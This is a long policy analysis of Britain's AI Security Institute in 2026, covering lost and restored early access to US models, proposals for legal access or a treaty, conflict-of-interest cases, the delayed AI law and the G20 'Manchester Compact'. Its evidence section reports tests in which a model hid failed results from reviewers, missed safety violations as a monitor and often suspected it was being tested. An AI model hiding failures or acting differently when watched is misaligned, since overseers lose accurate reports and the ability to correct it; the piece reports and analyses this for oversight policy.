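On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

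The stated purpose was to secure American systems before partners got the models. This makes some sense, because if a new model can find unknown weaknesses in government software, officials will want to fix them before more people can use it. However, the risk from giving AISI access is fairly small, because AISI does not hold a copy of the model that someone could steal. British testers could also help find the weaknesses sooner.

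A senior American official gave Politico a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra may be consistent with that policy, since American agencies could have tested Astra first.

A rule that gives an American agency the first review would not necessarily shut Britain out. If a company allows three weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and the American review takes one week, AISI has two weeks left. If the review takes all three weeks, AISI gets the model on the same day as everyone else. Britain's early access would therefore depend on how quickly the American agency worked and whether the company was willing to delay its launch.

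The number of models the request affected is unclear. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, but neither company confirmed it. AISI had Opus 5.5 by October, when it published experiments on the model.

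Trump had also said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which suggests that the objection was partly political. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute had made a similar point about Mythos 5.1. In his view, Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network that relies on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

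### The reversal, and what is actually confirmed

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give AISI early access. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the change a big win for Britain but expected a fight, because the British government was preparing to call for tougher security measures and international regulation.

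Nobody has publicly explained the reversal. British lobbying may have worked, although it had failed in June. The administration was also becoming more open to safety rules. Two days before the reversal, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

Much of the story still rests on unnamed sources.

| Claim | Who said so | How firm it is |
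|---|---|---|
| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | The Cabinet Office | Confirmed on the record |
| AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | Unnamed sources in the Financial Times; AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged the lack of access | Confirmed in substance |
| The White House asked both companies to make Britain wait | A person familiar with the matter and a senior American official in Politico; a British official in Bloomberg | Well supported, but all three are unnamed |
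| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to it | Plausible; Anthropic declined to comment |
| The White House withdrew the request | The Telegraph | Reported; the White House did not immediately respond |

Anthropic's launch announcement partly supports the fourth claim. In it, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the American government to give more partners access, at home and abroad.

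The length of the interruption is also uncertain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, and neither report gives the date of the decision it describes. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 forty days before the Telegraph's story, so the practical effect may have begun much earlier.

The reversal also allowed the companies to share their models but did not require them to. AISI clearly kept working with OpenAI, since by 1 December it had tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards switched off.

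### The weakness of an institute without powers

AISI had always needed the companies' consent to access their models. The dispute showed that it also needs the consent of the US government, over which it has even less influence.

Access could also become a bargaining chip in unrelated disputes. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain might get software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship", a reference to its regulation of online speech. That regulation has no bearing on how well AISI tests models, but a British minister who knows that access is at risk might hesitate to annoy Washington on other issues.

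Losing AISI as a tester would harm other countries as well as Britain. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If only American agencies tested new models, other governments would have to trust their conclusions. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported growing concern about how little the Trump administration had disclosed about its AI security framework.

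McBride called any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years "unserious". This seems too pessimistic, since access reportedly returned within weeks of his remark. But a government planning for the next decade can't assume that every dispute will end as quickly.

Even if AISI had reliable early access to a model and found it dangerous, the company could still release it. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the government's.

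### A legal right of access

The committee listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's safety framework. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex had made the same complaint in September, saying that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A law would free AISI from having to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. It might also help companies that want to cooperate, because they could tell Washington they had no choice.

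But such a law would be hard to apply to American companies. The committee noted that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there. The condition would have applied to Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model but more safeguards. If the American government forbade a company to share a model and the British government required it, the company would probably obey the American government and release the model late in Britain or not at all.

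A legal power might also cause AISI to lose the informal help and early versions that companies now give it voluntarily. The European Union's experience is not very encouraging either. Despite the AI Office's powers, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only on 10 September, after months of talks, and did not have Mythos 5.1. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, so its limited access is weak evidence about what the AI Office could obtain.

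A British power would still be worth having for models that companies do sell in Britain. It would not have prevented the September dispute.

### A treaty

Britain could deal with the American government directly through an international agreement. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called in September for a new treaty for the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence", after two Anthropic researchers warned that AI could kill everyone. The committee listed an international convention among the five approaches it thought might be necessary.

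If the United States joined, a treaty could settle who tests a model, in what order and for how long. It would also apply to all developers in the participating countries, so no company would lose ground to a rival by waiting for the testers.

Getting the United States to join would be difficult. Trump had repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements, though his position was softening by October. Negotiations could also take years, while companies release new models every few weeks. A bilateral agreement limited to testing would be easier to reach than a treaty on superintelligence, and Britain could build on the 2024 agreement. But that agreement did not stop the White House from making its request, so a new one would need firmer terms.

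### Testing after release

AISI could instead focus more on models already in use. This needs much less permission, as the Kimi K3 assessment showed. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that testing before release remains necessary but should no longer be the main control. It wants developers to release models in stages, monitor them live, handle incidents properly and seek reauthorisation periodically. Live monitoring could also catch behaviour that a model suppresses when it detects a test.

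The drawback is that some harm may already have happened. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. AISI also could not have bought access to Mythos 5.1 as a customer, because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. AISI would learn much less about the underlying model from a public version with its filters on. Live monitoring also leaves AISI dependent on the companies, because they hold the records of how people use their models. AISI would need their consent, or a law, to see those records.

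Testing after release is therefore a useful addition, and AISI already does some of it, but it is a poor substitute for early access to the most dangerous models.

### Specialising in verification

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to develop work that depends less on its relationships with the leading laboratories. One possibility is verification, meaning technical ways to check a claim about an AI system without trusting whoever makes it. For example, two countries that agreed to limit the training of large models would need a way to check each other's data centres. Another possibility is technology to identify AI agents and trace what they have done. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, the Substack writer tomsmilton argues that early work on such technologies could bring Britain economic growth and international leverage as well as security.

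Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to support Britain's assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for customers. AISI could help set the standard that firms must meet before they check AI used in critical infrastructure, and Britain's accreditation service could certify the firms that meet it. Projections put the global assurance market at up to $276 billion by 2030, although such forecasts deserve little trust.

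Verification suits a country that wants to be an honest broker, and a treaty would need it. But the tools may take years to develop and would be of limited use until governments or companies agreed to let someone install them. AISI might also lose the experts who joined to work on the newest models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff. The assurance role would also require ministers to widen the institute's mandate.

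The proposal makes most sense as insurance against losing access to American models. If AISI builds skills that other countries need, it will still matter without that access. It should not give up early access voluntarily, because its staff keep up with the technology by testing unreleased models.

### Sunak, Clifford and Anthropic

Some critics worry more about British officials getting too close to the companies than about Britain losing access to them. Two prominent people from British AI policy have taken jobs at Anthropic.

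Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, became a paid part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. He told ACOBA in 2025 that he would give high-level advice on economic and geopolitical trends but not on specific British policies, and that he would donate his pay to a charity he had set up with his wife. The Cabinet Office found that he had made no decisions specific to Anthropic in office. ACOBA concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward, but it saw a risk of unfair influence and of his using what he had learned in government.

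It therefore barred him from lobbying the British government or starting any contact with it on Anthropic's behalf, and from advising on government contracts. Anthropic confirmed in writing that it would keep him away from such work. These bans expired two years after he left office in July 2024, before the September dispute. The ban on using privileged information has no end date, and as an MP he is separately forbidden to do paid lobbying.

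Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic caused more trouble. He had been the prime minister's AI adviser, had written the government's AI action plan, and was chair of ARIA, the agency behind Safeguarded AI. His appointment to lead Anthropic's work with governments outside North America became public on 2 September 2026, and he initially planned to stay at ARIA. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). ARIA was also a paying customer of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

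The science minister, McDonald (2026), replied that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford had to stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and could not use ARIA's information to help the company. Anthropic said he had played no part in ARIA's commercial dealings with it. Clifford decided to resign on 6 September, saying he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work, but agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. During that time, ARIA could not form new partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying the safeguards.

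After Matt Clifford resigned, a second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) why ministers had initially let him stay as chair. Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, complained that British start-ups would now compete against a lobbyist who was supposed to be their champion. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* quotes Clifford's explanation that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's effects, and that Anthropic took this seriously.

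Neither man ran AISI's tests, and there is no evidence that either influenced them. Their connections did not get Britain access to Mythos 5.1. The broader worry is that officials may be lenient with a company they hope to work for later, and rules that apply after they leave office do little to prevent this.

AISI's conduct in 2026 counts against the suspicion that it had become lenient with AI companies. It named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models when it published findings of their misbehaviour, including on 28 September, when its access was in doubt. But outsiders can judge only what AISI publishes. It could reassure them by disclosing the terms on which each company shares models, including whether the company can delay or edit the findings.

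## The promised British law and the plan for a G20 agreement

Labour won the July 2024 general election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. As of December 2026, Britain still has no such law. Andy Burnham's government wants an international agreement first, and hopes to reach one in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20, the main forum of the world's large economies.

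### A bill that kept slipping

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for a session of Parliament, ministers committed only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and their list of bills did not include one on AI.

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate within the following year. He wanted to turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and to make AISI an arm's-length body, with more independence from ministers. With both changes in place by 2026, AISI would have had a legal claim to test models sold in Britain and a more secure position when Burnham abolished the department it was part of.

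The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the new Trump administration and worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June, Kyle was planning a larger bill that would also deal with copyright, including whether companies may train models on other people's work without permission. This was probably a mistake for safety, because a short bill on testing would have affected perhaps a dozen companies, while a bill on copyright concerned every publisher, musician and film studio in the country.

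Burnham's government now plans to delay a dedicated AI law at home until it has sought common safeguards abroad, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although MPs are pressing for stronger domestic oversight. Existing laws on data protection and online harm still apply to AI, but none requires a developer to show that a frontier model is safe before releasing it.

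### The measures of October 2026

On 12 October the government announced a set of measures against AI risks, described in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The most concrete measure extended two pilots in which officials had used frontier AI to look for weaknesses in government computer systems. The pilots had helped find and fix more than a thousand weaknesses.

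On legislation, the government said only that it would explore changing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, to cover the risk of AI systems evading human oversight. The bill tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Operators would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

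They would also look at how organisations could identify and report near misses. Airlines have long reported these, because a near collision can reveal the same fault as a crash. The July incident in AISI's tests was a near miss, and a rule limited to successful attacks would not have covered it.

Meanwhile, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to an emergency caused by AI agents. Such an emergency could spread faster and further than the ones governments usually plan for. The government also promised to support AI verification and to give details in the coming months. On the same day, AISI proposed technical best practices, which developers are free to ignore.

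None of this is the law Labour promised in its manifesto, which was meant to regulate the companies that build AI models. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mainly regulates the organisations that criminals attack. A water company would have to report an attack by an AI agent, but the agent's developer would not have to report that the agent had misbehaved in testing. Bringing data centres into the bill may affect some AI companies, but it would regulate how they protect their buildings and networks, not what their models do.

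Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". He told developers who could not adequately control a model's risks, "do not release the system". Companies promised almost exactly this in Seoul in 2024, and the government is still only requesting it.

The prime minister's AI Taskforce, under Lord Vallance, is leading the wider work. On 30 November Burnham added a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The committee could matter more for legislation than the taskforce, because Cabinet committees settle disputes between departments and their decisions bind the whole government. An AI law would need agreement from the departments responsible for business, culture and security.

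### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Some politicians want a much stronger law. On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill. Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all mental work. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating such a system in Britain.

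Three days later the campaign group ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, and came from parties including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party. They also asked him to use the G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing" behind an international agreement.

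The government answered that the bill was not the right approach. Burnham's other statements that month help to explain why. He told reporters that expert warnings had made him think again about AI but that he did not want to become a "doom-monger" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He was also about to meet Donald Trump for the first time as prime minister and planned to assure him that Britain would take a measured approach. That assurance would have been hard to believe if he had backed a ban that week.

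Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law. Very few bills introduced this way pass without government support, because the government controls most of the Commons timetable. Sobel's bill was therefore always more likely to influence the wider argument than to become law. Its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was due on 13 November.

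### Law, voluntary cooperation or a ban

Competition between developers is the best reason for a law. A company that spends an extra two months making a model safe may lose customers to one that does not, so even a company that wants to be careful has a reason to hurry. Several developers have already weakened the safety promises they made in Seoul, partly because of what their rivals might do. A law would apply the same minimum safety standard to all developers.

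Such a law could be modest. It might require developers to follow a published safety framework, report serious incidents and near misses, and give AISI access before they sell a model in Britain. The better companies already do most of this, so it would require little more of them. New models would not make the law outdated, because AISI could change its tests without asking Parliament.

Supporters of voluntary cooperation reply that AISI learns more because companies have little to fear from it. Even a law that compels a company to hand over a model can't easily make its engineers explain what worries them. Burdensome rules could also delay a model's release to British users, including hospitals and security teams.

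This is a good argument against a heavy-handed law, but a weaker one against the modest law described above. Companies could still share more than the minimum, and would still want AISI's advice. Voluntary cooperation also tends to fail when it matters most, because a company can stop cooperating if it disagrees with AISI about whether a model is safe, or if its own government objects. In September, for example, Britain lost early access to one of Anthropic's models.

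The European Union has gone much further than Britain, giving the European Commission legal powers that AISI lacks. Since August 2026 the AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The case for a ban starts with the risk of a permanent mistake. With most technologies, society can investigate an accident and write better rules, but if a superintelligent system escaped human control, there might be no second attempt. Testing the system before release would not help much, since it could be dangerous inside the laboratory as soon as it existed. Supporters of a ban need only show that nobody knows how to control such a system and that most of the benefits of AI are available without building one, not that disaster is likely. AISI now accepts much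 of the first of these claims.

Such a law faces serious practical objections. Models improve gradually, so the law would need a measurable limit that a developer could recognise before crossing it. A limit on computing power would be easy to enforce but crude, because better methods let companies build more capable models with less of it. A limit on ability would address the concern more directly but would depend on tests that models can increasingly detect. Britain acting alone would also stop very little. Google DeepMind has many of its researchers in London, but its American owner could move the work to California.

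A British ban would therefore be useful mainly as a step towards an international one, which is how the signatories presented it. The government can reasonably reject a ban for now, but its objections do not justify postponing the more modest law, and ministers have not given a convincing reason for the delay.

### How MPs keep watch on AISI

MPs have also complained about their access to AISI. Because the institute is part of a government department and has no founding statute, it does not have to give Parliament an annual report or say which models it has tested. A select committee, a group of MPs who examine a department's work, can invite AISI's staff to give evidence. But under long-standing rules, civil servants answer such committees on behalf of ministers, so a researcher who disagreed with government policy could not say so without breaking them.

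The move to the Cabinet Office made this harder. The Commons science committee has followed AISI closely, but it was set up to examine the department that Burnham abolished. The business committee has also investigated AI safety, and a third committee normally examines the Cabinet Office. All three may see part of AISI's work without any being clearly responsible for it.

Some secrecy is unavoidable, and a company would share less if its confidential material might come up at a public hearing. A small parliamentary committee of MPs and peers already examines the secret work of the intelligence agencies in private. A similar committee for AISI would let someone outside government check whether ministers were acting on its findings.

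In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, the political journalist Taylor (2026) wrote in October that AISI was in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew louder. It has to keep the trust of companies that share their models, governments that could block this sharing, and MPs who want to know whether it works. An arm's-length body of the kind Kyle promised, with a duty to report to Parliament, would have given MPs a stronger claim to that information.

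### The letter of 29 November

MPs did get to read one piece of AISI's advice, because Burnham asked the institute to publish it. AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to him on 29 November. The next day he quoted their letter to the Liaison Committee, the group of Commons committee chairs that regularly questions the prime minister.

De Zoete and Burnikell drew a worrying conclusion from two claims. The first was that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that this is speeding up development. If this continued until people were no longer needed, AI systems would design their own successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, quotes the directors as writing that this prospect "has come a lot closer in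 recent months".

The directors' second claim was that safety methods are not keeping up. According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), they wrote that nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably do what its developers want. They also saw no reliable evidence that current techniques would be enough for much more capable systems.

Together, these trends would mean that AI systems took over more of their own development just as people became less able to monitor them. The directors believed that AI abilities could outpace oversight on the current course, but said they "remain highly uncertain". Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes a further warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was "already under way".

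### How good the evidence is

On the first claim, the directors cited figures from two companies. OpenAI valued its researchers' use of AI agents in September at about twice the researchers' pay, excluding company shares. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

Both figures show that the companies rely heavily on AI, but neither says how much faster research is going. OpenAI's figure measures the value of the agents' use, not what they discovered. It also leaves out shares, which can be a large part of a researcher's pay. Anthropic's figure has a different limitation, because speeding up part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before. If AI does a share f of the work, and does it s times as fast as people, the whole job speeds up by

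1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI works ten times as fast as people and does 26% of the work, research goes only about 1.3 times as fast. At 50% the figure is 1.8, at 90% it is 5.3, and at 100% it is 10. This calculation simplifies real research, where experiments have to wait for computers and leading a project is not the same as doing all of it. But it helps to explain the directors' warning about late evidence, because most of the acceleration comes as people leave the last few steps.

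AISI's own measurements also support the claim, since they show models' hacking ability improving faster and faster (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*).

METR published similar findings on 20 November. The length of task that models complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which are in software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. These tasks are closer to the daily work of an AI laboratory than hacking is, so the results are the most relevant public evidence on whether AI can help to build AI.

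At METR's rate, the length of the tasks models can do would grow about tenfold in a year, from 27 hours today to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks, by the time G20 leaders meet in November 2027. The trend may well slow or speed up before then. METR also warned that these abilities are getting harder to measure, and a model that succeeds half the time is still far from able to run a laboratory without people.

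The second claim has firmer support, much of it from AISI's own tests. In one evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. When the model itself reviewed records for safety violations, it missed known violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also read the written reasoning. This is surprising because developers hope this reasoning will make misbehaviour easier to catch. Perhaps a persuasive justification can mislead an AI reviewer as well as a human one.

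The 19% figure matters because people cannot read everything that thousands of AI researchers produce, so companies will want other models to check that work. If three reviewers each missed 19% of violations independently, only about 0.7% would get past all of them. But three copies of the same model would probably miss many of the same ones, and adding more copies would help much less than adding independent reviewers.

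In 85% of its runs, GPT-6.2 Astra also suspected it was being tested, so it may have hidden the failed results only because it thought nothing was at stake.

An institute that studies AI risk has some interest in ministers taking that risk seriously, and the Budget had just put another £500 million into frontier AI testing and cyber defence. Even so, the letter does not read like a bid for money, because it stresses uncertainty and does not predict a date. The evidence shows that development is speeding up and that methods of control are unreliable, but not that recursive self-improvement is imminent. A government that waited for proof of that might get it too late to act.

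### The four guardrails

Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" and that people must always keep control of AI. A recent cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had forced services offline, and he said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. According to Woollacott, the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

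He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact", named after the city that will host the 2027 summit, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). The compact would rest on four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The table compares these guardrails with current practice and lists some questions negotiators would have to answer.

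| Guardrail | Current practice | Still to settle |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Companies rely on imperfect training, monitoring and containment | How a developer would prove control, and what happens if it can't |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Reporting varies by company and country | What counts as an incident, who receives the report and how soon |
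| Independent experts can check that developers manage the risks | AISI tests models with the companies' consent | Which experts see which models, and how early |
| AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Companies add safeguards, which testers keep breaking | What to do about powerful models that anyone can download |

The guardrails are sensible, and vague enough that hardly any government would object to them in principle. Developers could accept most of them too. The last column shows the difficulty, particularly in the first row. If no known method ensures that a model behaves as intended, a strict version of that guardrail would prohibit models already on sale, while a version requiring developers only to try would change very little.

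AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The standards will be the first real indication of how strict Burnham wants the compact to be. He has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

### The obstacles

The United States is the largest obstacle. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials said in September they would ask the G20 not to create any new institutions for governing AI. Trump has acknowledged some risks, but has called warnings of an existential threat a "HOAX". He did not rule out all work with Britain on AI. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Burnham's first speech to the United Nations included news of a partnership with the United States on AI in defence, as well as the push for global rules that Trump rejected.

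Burnham therefore has to find terms that Washington would not see as creating a new regulator. Shared technical standards are the most promising option, because American officials already work on them with AISI. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of an analysis by Politico, reports that Britain's first task at the G20 will be to build consensus on such standards. It also lists several difficulties, including China's ambitions, warnings from technology companies and tensions within the British government.

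Burnham only recently came to take the risks of AI seriously. He admitted that he had needed persuading to give the AI minister a seat in Cabinet, and told MPs it was "unbelievable" how much the issue had grown in his four months in office. Some of his more technically minded colleagues mocked the remark on WhatsApp. Their impatience is understandable, since Britain had hosted a summit on these risks three years earlier. But his change of mind may help him persuade other leaders who are not yet convinced.

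Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, welcomed the idea that Britain could lead on preventing a loss of control, but argued that it needs both the United States and China to take part. He is right about any agreement meant to limit the most advanced systems. If one of the two refused, its companies could keep developing those systems, and companies in the other country would soon demand the same freedom.

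The plan follows the example of Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, who used the role in 2009 to strengthen financial regulation after the banking crisis. Burnham has a harder case to make, because Brown's colleagues had just watched banks collapse, while Burnham is asking leaders to act on a danger that most of them have not experienced. The 2009 summit also set up a new institution, the Financial Stability Board, and Washington now opposes creating one for AI. In September 2026 the Board's chair used his position to warn finance ministers that cyber risk driven by AI was the most immediate threat to financial stability.

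Time is also short, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. If METR's trend continues, the models that negotiators discuss at the start of Britain's presidency will be well out of date by the end of it. An agreement that named particular abilities or tests could be obsolete by the time leaders signed it, so the compact would need a way to update its standards without another summit. Someone would have to make those updates, which again raises the question of a permanent institution.

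If the United States or China refuses, Britain could try a smaller agreement. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. Canada had already said it would press the G20 to consider public safety as well as innovation. Countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and the members of the EU could require the same tests and incident reports from any company that wanted to sell to them, and a developer would find it much harder to ignore all of them than Britain alone. But they could not control what a company did in its own laboratory in California or Shenzhen, where recursive self-improvement would begin.

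Even if the G20 agreed to everything in Manchester, the compact would take effect only as each government wrote it into its own rules, because the G20 cannot compel its members. For Britain, the guardrail on independent checks would probably mean giving AISI the legal right of access that ministers have put off since 2024. Ministers could draft that law now, during the negotiations. They would have a stronger case for asking other countries to accept outside testers if British law already required it.
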